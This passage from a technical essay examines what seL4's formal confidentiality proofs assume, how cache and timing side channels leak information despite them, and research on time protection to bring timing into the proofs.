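Another channel involved interrupts, the signals that devices send to the processor. The kernel did not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's. Here too, the team added a condition instead of rewriting the code. The system must start with every interrupt disabled except the timer's, which only the kernel receives. Programs that operate devices therefore have to check repeatedly whether a device needs attention, which was already common practice in kernels built for separation.

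The developers had expected two other problems. The first was the original scheduler. According to *Verified information flow security*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, it leaked information through its decisions because nobody had designed it to enforce isolation, so the team replaced it. The second was *synchronous endpoints*, a way of sending messages in which the sender waits until the message is received. The sender learns something about the receiver from the wait, so information flows both ways. The policy treats partitions connected this way as able to send information to each other, and the team proved that nothing leaks beyond them.

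The C code stayed the same apart from the scheduler and one minor change to make verification easier. Murray and colleagues write that the proof made seL4 no more secure than before. It did produce strong evidence about the kernel and an exact description of how to configure it. For instance, the theorem does not apply if an administrator enables other interrupts.

### Registers that the kernel never reads

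The check detects missing state only if the kernel reads that state, so it would miss the uncleared registers in Murray and colleagues' example. The kernel never bases a decision on those registers, and leaving them out of the model therefore creates no visible choice in the specification.

In the model, a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory pages assigned to it. This is a coverage assumption about what programs can read, and the proof cannot test it. The free account in the capped-agent example goes undetected for the same reason, since the gate never checks how many accounts the agent has.

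A similar fault occurred in a real release. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that the kernel did not properly preserve one Arm register when it switched between threads (separately running parts of programs), so one thread could overwrite the value that another would later read. The fault affected only threads that run with an operating system's privileges inside a virtual machine, and the developers rated it medium severity. The kernel could itself overwrite this register, unlike the one in the 2013 example.

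The fault also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that switching between threads works correctly. It had been present on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, since version 9.0.0. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, had already proved integrity for that architecture in 2025, meaning that programs cannot change data without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). The proof was still valid, but its assumption about thread switching was false.

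### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation lists seven assumptions behind its proofs. It doesn't sort them by kind, but most are clearly about either accuracy or coverage.

| Assumption | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | About 340 lines of hand-written Arm assembly code are correct | Accuracy |
| Hardware | The machine works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Accuracy |
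| Hardware management | The kernel manages caches and address-translation buffers correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour | Both |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines of startup code put the kernel into the right initial state | Accuracy |
| Virtual memory | The developers have identified and proved every condition needed for the kernel's own memory access to behave normally | Mostly coverage |
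| Direct memory access | No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or any that does behaves properly | Mostly coverage |
| Information channels | The hardware model contains every relevant channel | Coverage |

An engineer can examine what the accuracy assumptions cover, for example by reviewing the 340 lines of assembly or testing the startup code. Hardware is harder to examine, and under Rowhammer it does not behave as the model predicts.

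Hardware management belongs in both groups. The assembly code has to operate the caches correctly, which is a matter of accuracy. The model also omits the caches, on the assumption that they don't affect what the kernel does. But caches may change the kernel's speed even when they don't change its results.

Virtual memory gives each program its own view of memory. The developers proved conditions under which the kernel's memory access behaves normally, but the proof checker does not require the list of conditions to be complete. The Foundation writes, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". An operator's list of resources can be incomplete in the same way, even if every item on it is correct.

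Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The model leaves out such devices, and one that misbehaves could overwrite the kernel. The Foundation therefore says the proof carries over only if the software controlling the device is formally verified. Murray and colleagues called the ban on direct memory access their strongest restriction on use of the verified kernel.

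The last assumption applies only to confidentiality. Unlike a proof that the kernel performs its operations correctly, a proof that a program cannot learn a secret depends on what else the program might observe. The Foundation knows this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing channels. Murray and colleagues named some of these channels in 2013. Partitions share caches, and a partition can overrun its turn if the kernel is still handling one of its requests when the turn should end. They argued that on ordinary modern hardware, designers can only reduce the capacity of such channels to a level that suits the risk.

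The confidentiality proof also relied on assumptions that the current list of assumptions does not give separately, including that partitions cannot communicate through an external device and that every partition is allowed to know the schedule and observe time passing. The current list no longer includes the compiler, which translates C into machine code, for architectures on which an automatic tool checks the translation.

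seL4's defect record supports the view that a proof leaves doubt mainly about its assumptions, at least for the parts that people can inspect. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that handles hardware and startup.

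Some of those defects were serious. Version 16.0.0 also fixed a cache maintenance fault, present in all previous versions, that could crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm, including in verified configurations. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, work on version 17.0.0 included an audit of code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in that release. An audit like this can find mistakes in code that the proofs assume is correct, but it is less suited to finding a channel that the hardware model omits, since there may be no faulty code to find.

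### The proof for 64-bit Arm

The 2013 theorem applied to 32-bit Arm processors. Trustworthy Systems announced a corresponding result for RISC-V in December 2021 (*Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V*). Proofcraft announced the AArch64 proof, funded by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on 21 August 2026. Together with the earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity, the AArch64 proof completes the formal argument that the kernel's code isolates programs on that architecture, under the assumptions listed above.

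The new proof had to deal with more state held in registers. Barry (2026), of Proofcraft, explains that it covers virtual processors, which let a guest operating system run on the kernel, and the floating-point unit. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where they can remain after a switch to another program. The proof needed new techniques to account for this leftover data.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) includes a kernel change that clears virtual-processor and floating-point state whenever the system switches between *domains*, seL4's term for groups of programs that share time slots. It also fixes a fault in which the kernel could undo a change to a virtual processor's timer registers. Barry found this fault while working on the integrity proof, and another developer, Alison Felizzi, found it independently. The proof work could reveal mistakes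 in how the kernel handled these registers once they were part of the model.

The earlier proofs required a single schedule, built into the kernel and fixed while the system ran. That requirement has since been relaxed. *seL4 15.0.0* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026) can load schedules while the system is running. Proofcraft, which wrote and verified the change, gives the example of a system that uses long time slots during startup and shorter ones afterwards.

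The proof covers confidentiality only between domains, not between programs that share one. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified configuration covers startup or the hardware that translates memory addresses for devices. It also lists a proof about the compiled machine code for a 32-bit Arm configuration but not for AArch64, where the proof would then still assume that the compiler is correct. Proofcraft had only started to verify that an AArch64 system begins in the configuration the theorem requires when it announced the confidentiality proof.

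The proof for AArch64 does not cover timing either. Domains that take turns on a processor share its caches, and the state of those caches affects how fast a program runs.

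## How much information leaks through timing on a verified kernel?

Programs on a verified kernel can still affect each other's speed, often through the processor's caches. A cache keeps copies of recently used data because main memory is much slower. It can't hold everything, so when one program loads new data, the processor may remove another program's older data to make room.

Suppose two researchers use the same desk on alternate days. The desk holds 20 books, and anything that doesn't fit goes back to the library. If one researcher leaves 20 books on the desk and returns to find only 8 of them, she can infer that her colleague fetched 12 others, without seeing their titles.

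A program can estimate how much memory another program has used by timing its own reads, even though it cannot look into the cache. Suppose it has 1,000 pieces of data in the cache, and reading one takes 5 nanoseconds from the cache or 100 from main memory. Reading all of them takes 5,000 nanoseconds. If another program has displaced 200 of them, it takes $800 \times 5 + 200 \times 100 = 24{,}000$ nanoseconds. A malicious program could send a number by varying how much memory it uses.

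seL4's proof does not rule this out, because the program reads the same values in both cases and the model leaves out time.

Checking a model against real hardware may not reveal such a gap. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof that programs on 32-bit Arm processors cannot leak information to each other. The proof uses a processor model of about 7,000 lines, derived from one that researchers had compared extensively with real chips. The model covers only registers, memory and a little other state, so an attacker in the model cannot measure time. The comparison with real chips supports the accuracy assumption for the parts in the model, but not the coverage assumption.

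### Measuring the leak

Nobody could yet prove anything about timing channels in a whole operating system, so Cock, Ge and colleagues measured them in *The Last Mile* (2014). They collected about 2,000 hours of observations on seL4 over twelve months. Most of their experiments concerned the cache, on six processors released between 2005 and 2012, five of them Arm designs and one from Intel.

Two programs took turns on one processor core and shared no memory. The sender displaced a chosen number of the receiver's cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache stores data, and the receiver counted how many lines of its data it could access in a fixed time. On Samsung's Exynos4412, when the sender displaced 8,000 lines, the receiver usually accessed about 20,000.

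Cock and colleagues recorded the results in a *channel matrix*. For every input $i$ (lines displaced) and output $o$ (lines the receiver got through), it contains the probability $P(o \mid i)$ of that output given that input. The Exynos matrix had 32,768 inputs and 45,000 outputs, or about 1.5 billion cells, and they estimated it from 1,000 observations per input.

The channel's capacity $C$ is the average number of bits that one observation can carry if the sender uses the inputs in the best proportions $p(i)$:

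$$C = \max_{p} \sum_{i,\,o} p(i)\, P(o \mid i)\, \log_2 \frac{P(o \mid i)}{\sum_{j} p(j)\, P(o \mid j)}$$

The fraction compares how likely an output is after one input with how likely it is overall. If the sender's choice makes no difference, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the capacity are both 0. If the receiver could tell all 32,768 inputs apart, the capacity would be 15 bits, since $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. In practice, neighbouring inputs often give the same output. The measured capacity was about 7 bits, as much as 128 perfectly distinguishable signals would carry.

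Multiplying the capacity by the number of observations per second, $f$, gives the bandwidth:

$$B = C \times f$$

Each observation took three one-millisecond turns, one for the sender and two for the receiver, so there were about 333 observations per second. The measured leak rate on the Exynos was 2,400 bits per second, or 7.2 bits per observation. At that rate, a 1,024-bit encryption key would leak in less than half a second, even though the kernel has a valid proof of confidentiality.

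### Defences on newer processors

Cock and colleagues tested two defences in the kernel. *Cache partitioning* gives each program memory that uses a separate part of the cache, so programs cannot displace each other's data. The kernel cannot divide the smallest and fastest cache this way, so it empties that cache whenever it switches programs.

*Instruction-based scheduling* takes away the receiver's clock. A kernel normally ends a program's turn after a fixed time, so the program can judge its speed by how much it gets done per turn. If the turn ends after a fixed number of instructions instead, a slowed program gets as much done per turn as a fast one. This required changing 18 lines of seL4's code on Arm, but it works only if the program has no other clock, so it can't have a network connection.

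The table gives the bandwidth of the cache channel in bits per second.

| Processor | Released | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | not measured | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

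Instruction-based scheduling worked almost perfectly on the 2005 chip but was nearly useless on the 2012 chip. The Intel chip leaked more under both defences than simpler Arm chips released several years later, so complexity seems to matter more than age.

On the Exynos, a turn should have ended after 100,000 instructions, enough for the receiver to get through exactly 10,000 lines. But the processor delivered the stop signal slightly late, by an amount that depended on the sender's use of the cache. The receiver got through about 4 to 12 extra lines, and this variation was enough to carry 400 bits per second.

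Partitioning worked better on the Exynos, but some information still leaked through the *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), a small store of recent address translations that partitioning does not divide. Emptying the TLB at every switch reduced the leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and Cock and colleagues could not find the source of the remaining leak. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would in theory leak in $1024 / 25 \approx 41$ seconds.

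These figures are for a sender that leaks on purpose. Cock and colleagues thought the remaining channels might be tolerable where programs leak only by accident, for instance on a shared cloud machine, but they were not certain.

### Unexpected channels

One of the channels Cock and colleagues found was new. They expected the processor's cycle counter, which programs can use to measure performance, to be an accurate clock. On the AM3358, it apparently missed a cycle whenever the processor wrongly predicted which way a program would branch. The sender could influence how often this happened and so send 1,100 bits per second through the counter's errors, even though elapsed time was unaffected. (The paper's introduction calls this the instruction counter, but the experiment concerns the cycle counter.) A kernel can close the channel by giving each program its own virtual counter.

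With partitioning, the same chip's cache channel had seemed to carry only 5 bits per second. When Cock and colleagues recorded a different quantity, they measured 2,900 bits per second, because a variation of perhaps a few cycles in when a turn ended could change the reading by a whole millisecond. The lower figure was correct for one way of observing the channel, but it was not an upper bound on what an attacker could learn.

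Timing can also leak information over a network. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took about 10 microseconds longer to reject one kind of altered message than another. An observer on a neighbouring machine could tell with near certainty which kind the server had received. An observer in Oregon, 12,000 kilometres from the server in Sydney, could still tell correctly from a single observation about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

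OpenSSL's developers had already released a fix meant to make the timing constant, but a neighbouring observer could still be right 62 per cent of the time. Cock and colleagues reduced this to 57 per cent by having the operating system delay replies until a set time. This also used less processor time than the official fix. They could not explain the small difference that remained.

### Real channels and sampling error

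If you toss two fair coins 100 times each, you might get 47 heads from one and 54 from the other just by chance. Similarly, two inputs can look distinguishable in a finite number of observations when they aren't, so a channel that carries no information can appear to have a small bandwidth.

To check for this, Cock and colleagues assumed that there was no channel, so every input would have the same distribution of outputs. They pooled the outputs from all inputs, drew 1,000 artificial data sets from the pool and calculated the apparent bandwidth of each. Any bandwidth in these data sets is sampling error. For the Exynos with partitioning, the highest apparent bandwidth was 15 bits per second and the measured bandwidth was 27, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With the TLB emptied as well, the highest was 13 and the measured bandwidth was 25. Every partitioning result in the table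 above was higher than the maximum from its artificial data sets.

The test cannot show that a channel is absent, because a measured bandwidth below the limit could mean either that there is no channel or that it is too small to detect. Collecting more data lowers the limit, but slowly. Cock and colleagues estimated that detecting a 10-bit-per-second channel on the partitioned Exynos would require 32,000 observations per input. With 32,768 inputs and 3 milliseconds per observation, that is about 36 days of continuous measurement. The sampling error falls in proportion to the number of observations, so detecting 1 bit per second would take about a year, and detecting one bit in ten seconds, the Orange Book's auditing threshold, would take about a decade.

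Rare events are also easy to miss. If one input produced an unusual output once in a million observations, an experiment with 10,000 observations per input would have about a 1% chance of detecting it.

More data would not help with a channel that nobody is observing. Cock and colleagues discovered the counter channel only because they noticed small irregularities while investigating something else. Measurement therefore has its own coverage problem, because it can quantify only the channels that somebody thought to test, and only as precisely as the experiment allows.

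### Channels that known techniques could not close

Two years later, in *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) asked whether an operating system could close all such channels, regardless of overhead. They tested six Intel and Arm processors, using programs that took turns on a single core. They ran the experiments on seL4 partly because its confidentiality proof rules out storage channels, so any leak had to be through timing.

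They measured channels through the data cache, the instruction cache, the TLB and two parts of the branch predictor, which guesses a program's next steps from its recent history. Then they cleared or switched off everything each processor allowed them to and measured again. None of the channels they retested closed completely. The table gives the size of one of the clearer remaining channels on each processor, in bits per signal sent.

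| Processor | Year | Channel | Before | After | Sampling limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 2012 | Branch history | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.023 |
| Intel Haswell (64-bit) | 2013 | Branch history | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Intel Skylake | 2015 | Branch history | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Arm Cortex-A9 | 2012 | Instruction cache | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Arm Cortex-A53 | 2014 | Branch history | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
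| Arm Cortex-A57 | 2015 | Instruction cache | 6 | 2.8 | 0.34 |

The branch-history channel had only two possible signals, so each signal could carry at most 1 bit. At 500 signals per second, that is at most 500 bits per second. The defences made no difference to this channel on the Intel chips, which had no instruction for clearing the branch predictor.

Ge and colleagues did not try to maximise these rates, and left out channels between cores, through shared buses and through components outside the processor. They argued that a processor's published instruction set is enough to write software that works correctly, but not software that keeps secrets. They wanted manufacturers to let the operating system divide or clear all the state that depends on what a program did earlier. Later work on *time protection*, operating-system measures that stop one program's activity from affecting another's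 timing, also needs this hardware support.

### Spectre

Murray and van Oorschot's two-line code fragment reads an entry from an array only after checking that the requested position lies within the array. Anyone reading the code would conclude that it can never load data from beyond the array's end. The Spectre attacks disproved the claim that the fragment changes only the part of the cache used by its own variables.

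A speculative processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the entry before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) explains that this does not restore the cache to its earlier state. Timing can then reveal a trace of data that the program should never have read.

This makes Spectre more serious than a channel that shows only how much memory a program uses. Spectre also undermined cryptographers' long-standing defence against timing leaks, writing code whose branches and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. *SILENT* (2025) cites Spectre and another attack, Hertzbleed, as evidence that this defence is not enough, and recommends measuring how long the code actually takes. Measurement is sensible, but it has the limits described above.

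Spectre involved both kinds of assumption. The model behind the claim about the array includes the cache, but the real cache changed in a way the model did not allow, so the model was inaccurate. It was inaccurate because it omitted speculative execution, which is a failure of coverage. An engineer could have noticed the discrepancy by comparing the real cache with the model's predictions. seL4's model has no cache, so engineers cannot make that comparison.

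### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The newest processors in the two seL4 studies date from 2015, so the studies' figures are not estimates for a machine sold today. Manufacturers and operating-system developers have added many defences since then, but researchers keep finding ways past them.

*Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports attacks that cross privilege boundaries with every Spectre defence switched on. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that two MIT researchers bypassed Intel's and AMD's protections and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes.

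VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) describes an attack that leaks 8 bytes (64 bits) per second from the Linux kernel on modern Intel processors, despite all enabled defences. That was enough to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the underlying problem also affects AMD and Arm processors. The hardware manufacturers told VUSec that software should use existing defensive mechanisms. Linux's developers have since added a defence.

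Newer architectures are vulnerable too. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on commercial RISC-V processors. On one chip, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes (about 2,700 bits) per second. That is close to the rate Cock and colleagues measured for an undefended cache channel, but their channel needed a cooperating sender, whereas this attack could read any part of the kernel's memory.

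These attacks show that assumptions about processors continue to fail, although they targeted Linux and so do not show how much seL4 leaks. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many failures of Spectre defences to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear descriptions of the attacker and overly optimistic assumptions. *SKYFALL* describes an attack on AMD processors in which leftover cache data exposes the contents of virtual machines that the hardware is supposed to protect even from the operating system's most privileged software.

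Some newly discovered channels do not need a clock. *Memory DisOrder* (2026) reports one that relies on processors sometimes changing the order in which memory operations take effect. It affects most mainstream processors and also graphics chips, and its precise cause is still unknown. Instruction-based scheduling might do little against such a channel, since it works by taking clocks away.

*CCX* (2026), which describes a system for running protected programs on Arm processors, warns that absolute statements about protection from these channels are nearly impossible to make, because most hardware defences have proved insufficient over time.

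Some proofs about AI agents now explicitly exclude timing. *PerMIT* (2026) presents machine-checked theorems about the integrity of an agent's long-term memory. Its model gives the protected part of the system no clock, but the theorems do not cover what an outsider might learn from how long the surrounding software takes. The design does address a storage channel much like the disk quota that surprised Millen. When the space for untrusted data runs out, the system must delete entries silently, because a visible error would carry information.

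## Can timing be brought inside the proof?

seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out time partly because nobody can say exactly how long a modern processor will take over each instruction, a detail that manufacturers leave unspecified. The researchers behind seL4 have been working on a way around this. If programs share nothing that affects their speed, one program cannot slow another down, and a proof that they share nothing doesn't have to mention any particular duration.

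### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued that an operating system should isolate programs in time, as it already does in memory. They implemented this in an experimental version of seL4. The kernel gives each program its own share of any state it can divide, resets the rest when it switches programs, and waits until a fixed time before starting the next one.

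Similarly, the two researchers with the shared desk could each have their own half of the bookshelf, and a porter could clear the desk every evening. A full desk takes longer to clear, so the porter would also have to unlock the room at the same time each morning, however early he finished.

The kernel divides the large caches by cache partitioning, as in the 2014 experiments. A cache can hold a given page of memory (a fixed-size block, usually 4 kilobytes) in only one region, known as the page's *colour*, so the kernel gives different programs pages of different colours. If a cache of size $S$ can hold any piece of data in $w$ different places, and pages have size $P$, then:

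$$\text{number of colours} = \frac{S}{w \times P}$$

The Arm chip that Ge and colleagues tested has a second-level cache of 1,024 kilobytes with $w = 16$. That gives $1024 / (16 \times 4) = 16$ colours, or eight for each of two programs. The smallest data cache on their Intel chip has 32 kilobytes and $w = 8$, so it has only one colour and cannot be divided between the programs. The kernel has to empty that cache instead, along with the TLB and the branch predictor.

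Programs also share the kernel, whose code is held in the caches too. Even with the programs' memory divided, a sender could signal by choosing which kernel operation to request, because different operations left different traces in the cache. Ge and colleagues measured 395 bits per second through this channel on the Intel chip, and closed it by giving each program its own copy of the kernel. The copies still had to share a little data, such as the current scheduling decision. The kernel read all of this data at every switch between programs, which was meant to leave the cache in the same state each time. It also blocked interrupts belonging to programs that weren't running.

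The table gives the size of six channels on the Intel chip, in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per signal.

| Channel | No protection | Time protection | Sampling limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

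In the 2016 study, the branch-history channel on Intel chips had carried a full bit per signal regardless of what the kernel did. Intel had since added a way to clear the branch predictor, and the channel disappeared. Ge and colleagues considered the instruction-cache result negligible, but the second-level cache still leaked. They attributed this to the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and loads them early. With the data prefetcher switched off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the limit of 4.1. On the Arm chip, all six channels fell to within the limit.

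Protection added fairly little overhead. Emptying the small caches took at most 27 microseconds per switch on the Intel chip and 45 on the Arm chip, compared with about 520 and 1,150 for emptying every cache. Ge and colleagues then ran each of four benchmarks alongside a hostile program, giving the two programs 10-millisecond turns and half the cache each. The benchmarks ranged from 5.5 per cent slower to 2 per cent faster. Some ran faster because the hostile program could no longer displace their data. Sending a message between programs took 13 to 15 per cent longer on the Arm chip and about as long as before on the Intel chip.

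### A proof without durations

Measurements like these cannot show that a channel is absent. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) argued that a proof could do so without exact durations, by treating the time a step takes as a "deterministic yet unspecified" function of the hardware's state.

Suppose program A holds a secret and program B runs next. In a simplified version of the argument, B's next step takes time

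$$\Delta t = f(v_B,\ d_B,\ z)$$

where $v_B$ is B's own data and instructions, $d_B$ is B's share of the divided state, and $z$ is the state that the kernel resets. Nobody has to know what $f$ is. It only has to give the same answer whenever it has the same inputs.

If two runs differ only in A's secret, the existing confidentiality theorem guarantees that $v_B$ is the same in both. A cannot affect $d_B$, because that share belongs to B. The kernel has reset $z$ to a fixed value $z_0$, whatever A did to it. The step therefore takes the same time in both runs, $f(v_B, d_B, z_0)$, however long that is. All three inputs are again equal after the step, so the same argument applies to every later step in B's turn.

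B must also start at the same moment in both runs, which is why the kernel waits. Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, included the wait in the first machine-checked version of the argument, published in 2023. Their model starts the next program at

$$T_{\text{start}} = T_0 + w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + w_3$$

Here $T_0$ is when the timer is due and $w_0$ is the longest that another interrupt can delay it. The other terms are the longest it can take to clear the kernel's shared data from the large caches ($w_1$), reset the state inside the core ($w_2$) and switch programs ($w_3$). If the four limits were 5, 10, 20 and 5 microseconds, B would always start 40 microseconds after the timer was due, even if the work took only 12 microseconds.

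In this model, time is a stored number, so a proof can treat it like any other state. Questions about timing channels therefore become questions about storage channels, which the seL4 team already knew how to answer.

The security property had to change too. In the device with the sensor, encryptor and radio, the encryptor may send information to the radio. Under seL4's original property, the radio may then learn anything the encryptor can observe. Once the model includes caches, this would permit leaks through the encryptor's cache. Sison and colleagues' property instead specifies which part of the encryptor's memory may reach the radio, and when. Their proof of this property for a generic operating system is about 7,900 lines long.

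Applying this to a real kernel raised another problem. The contents of a cache depend on the order in which the kernel uses memory, and that order is unknown because compilers and processors both rearrange memory accesses. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, replaced the order with a set, the *touched addresses*, which contains every address that the kernel might use. If the set is $\{1, 2\}$, the kernel might read 1 and then write to 2, or read 2 five times in a row, and the proof covers every such sequence. The set may include addresses that the kernel never uses, as long as this holds:

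$$\text{touched addresses} \subseteq \text{addresses in the running program's partition}$$

Under the theorem, nothing leaks through the timing state in the model if the kernel meets three requirements. It must satisfy the older confidentiality property, extended so that the addresses touched must also match between runs. It must also always satisfy the condition above and carry out each switch correctly.

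The formal work also exposed a mistake that the measurements had not revealed. Reading the shared kernel data at every switch leaves the cache in a known state only if one knows how the cache chooses which data to discard, and manufacturers generally don't disclose this. Buckley and colleagues found that almost all of the shared data could be divided between programs. The small remainder is a link to the program group that runs next, and the kernel always uses it in the same way.

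### A rule instead of a list

The model treats the caches, predictors and buffers that get reset as one block of state instead of listing them, and the proof allows a program to change that block in any way. A component that nobody had thought of would therefore do no harm, as long as the reset reached it. By contrast, Kemmerer's analysis missed any resource without a row in its table, and the agent's cap doesn't count any resource that is not on its list.

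Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, compared the two approaches in hardware. They added a reset instruction, fence.t, to an open-source processor built on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may extend. They compared three versions of the instruction with a reset done only in software. The table shows what leaked through one configuration of the data cache.

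| What the kernel resets | Leak (millibits per signal) | Channel detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,629 | Yes |
| The cache, using existing instructions | 1,165 | Yes |
| Components known to leak | 10.7 | Yes |
| A longer list of components | 248 | Yes, intermittently |
| Everything without an exemption | 21.9 | No (limit 27.8) |

Wistoff and colleagues drew up the longer list by searching the processor's design for less obvious components, such as the pseudo-random number generator that decides which cache line to discard. Resetting the components on this list closed most channels, but the one in the data cache sometimes came back. The components did not all reset at the same time, so information could pass from one that had not yet reset to one that had. The circuit that handles failed cache lookups also left a trace after the reset, and even a complete list would not have prevented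 either problem.

The last version, *Microreset*, clears every flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) in the core except those in the registers that programs rely on and in the circuit that controls the reset, which the engineers exempted. If an engineer forgets to exempt a register, the reset wipes part of a program's data, and the program will probably fail in testing. When engineers instead list the components to clear and forget one, the processor still computes correctly, so the leak may go unnoticed. Microreset still needs some lists, because the memory arrays inside caches must be cleared separately, and an exemption that is too generous could reopen a channel.

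Wistoff and colleagues tested Microreset on five components, each with two cache designs. Nine of the ten results were within the sampling limit, and the tenth was 13.5 millibits against a limit of 13.4. Roughly one closed channel in twenty should exceed such a limit by chance, so we would expect results like these if all ten channels were closed.

They also showed why the kernel has to wait. Without a reset, a receiver could learn about 1.3 bits per signal from how long it had been off the processor. Resetting without waiting increased this to 7.3 bits, out of a possible 8, because the cache takes longer to empty when the sender has changed more of it. With both the reset and the wait, the leak was 1.4 millibits, within the limit of 1.6. Together they added fewer than 21,000 processor cycles to a switch, which is about 2 per cent of the processor's time at a billion cycles and a thousand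 switches per second.

The rule depends on a coverage assumption that the proof does not establish. Heiser and colleagues state that the mechanisms for dividing and resetting must account for all the hardware state that influences execution time. They also assume that the mechanisms work correctly, which is an accuracy assumption. If the prefetcher on the 2018 Intel chip caused the remaining leak, as Ge and colleagues believed, it violates the coverage assumption.

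Even so, this premise is easier to examine than a claim that somebody has found every channel. A reviewer can check a processor's design to see whether the kernel divides or resets each component that stores anything. With a closed design, only the manufacturer can do this. The model also assumes that programs affect timing state only by using memory. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the model would not represent a feature that programs affect in another way, but they expect such a feature to be easy to add.

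### What the hardware has to promise

Time protection needs a stronger contract between hardware and software than ordinary instruction sets provide. The kernel must be able to divide or reset all timing state, as Ge and colleagues asked in 2016. Each reset must also have a known maximum duration, and the kernel needs a reliable way to wait until a set time.

In July 2026, Sison reviewed what ordinary processors lack in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The Intel and Arm platforms in the Trustworthy Systems group's earlier tests had no instruction to reset much of the state inside the core, and the kernel could not always switch off the features that held it. The Intel platform could not empty its first-level caches without emptying all the others. Intel had announced an instruction for the first-level data cache by 2018, but it was not yet available for the chip that Ge and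 colleagues used, and there was none for the instruction cache. No platform had hardware support for waiting until a set time, although waiting in software worked well in measurements. According to the group's project page, *Time Protection*, complete time protection is not possible on present hardware.

The missing features now exist on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform from ETH Zürich. Its fence.t instruction resets the core and waits. The kernel can also divide the last-level cache into parts, which can differ in size, unlike colours, and empty each part separately. PlanV, a company in Munich, is to verify the circuit that carries out fence.t. A proof about the design would then replace one of the accuracy assumptions. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add the instruction to the standard.

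### The unfinished proof for seL4

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets the condition on touched addresses. The project stopped when its Australian research grant ran out, and restarted in 2025 with funding from Germany's Cyberagentur. Sison (2026) described its progress in *Where are we with Time Protection?* at the seL4 Summit in September.

The original plan was for the kernel's specification to record each address as the kernel used it. But many existing proofs rely on the fact that reading memory changes nothing, and recording an address is a change. The specification updated the record in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the proofs, they still failed in more than 685 places: about 245 in the proofs of the kernel's basic invariants, 94 in those about access control and 346 in those about information flow. There were an unknown number of other failures in the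 levels between the specification and the C code. These proof failures do not indicate faults in the kernel.

The new plan fixes the permitted addresses in advance and aims to prove that the kernel never holds a reference to anything outside them. If the kernel has no such reference, it can't access anything outside those addresses, so the proof doesn't need a log of every access, and reading memory no longer has to change anything.

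Sison reported that the team had connected the specification to the 2023 framework except for the proof that the specification satisfies this property, which was in progress. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, had shown on a small part of the kernel how to carry the property down to the C code, and argued that the method would work for the rest.

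The first complete proof would cover only programs that are not allowed to communicate at all. One-way communication is harder to cover. Suppose a sensor writes its readings into memory it shares with an encryptor. When the encryptor reads them, it changes what is in the cache, and the sensor can detect this the next time it uses the same memory, so information flows back from the encryptor to the sensor.

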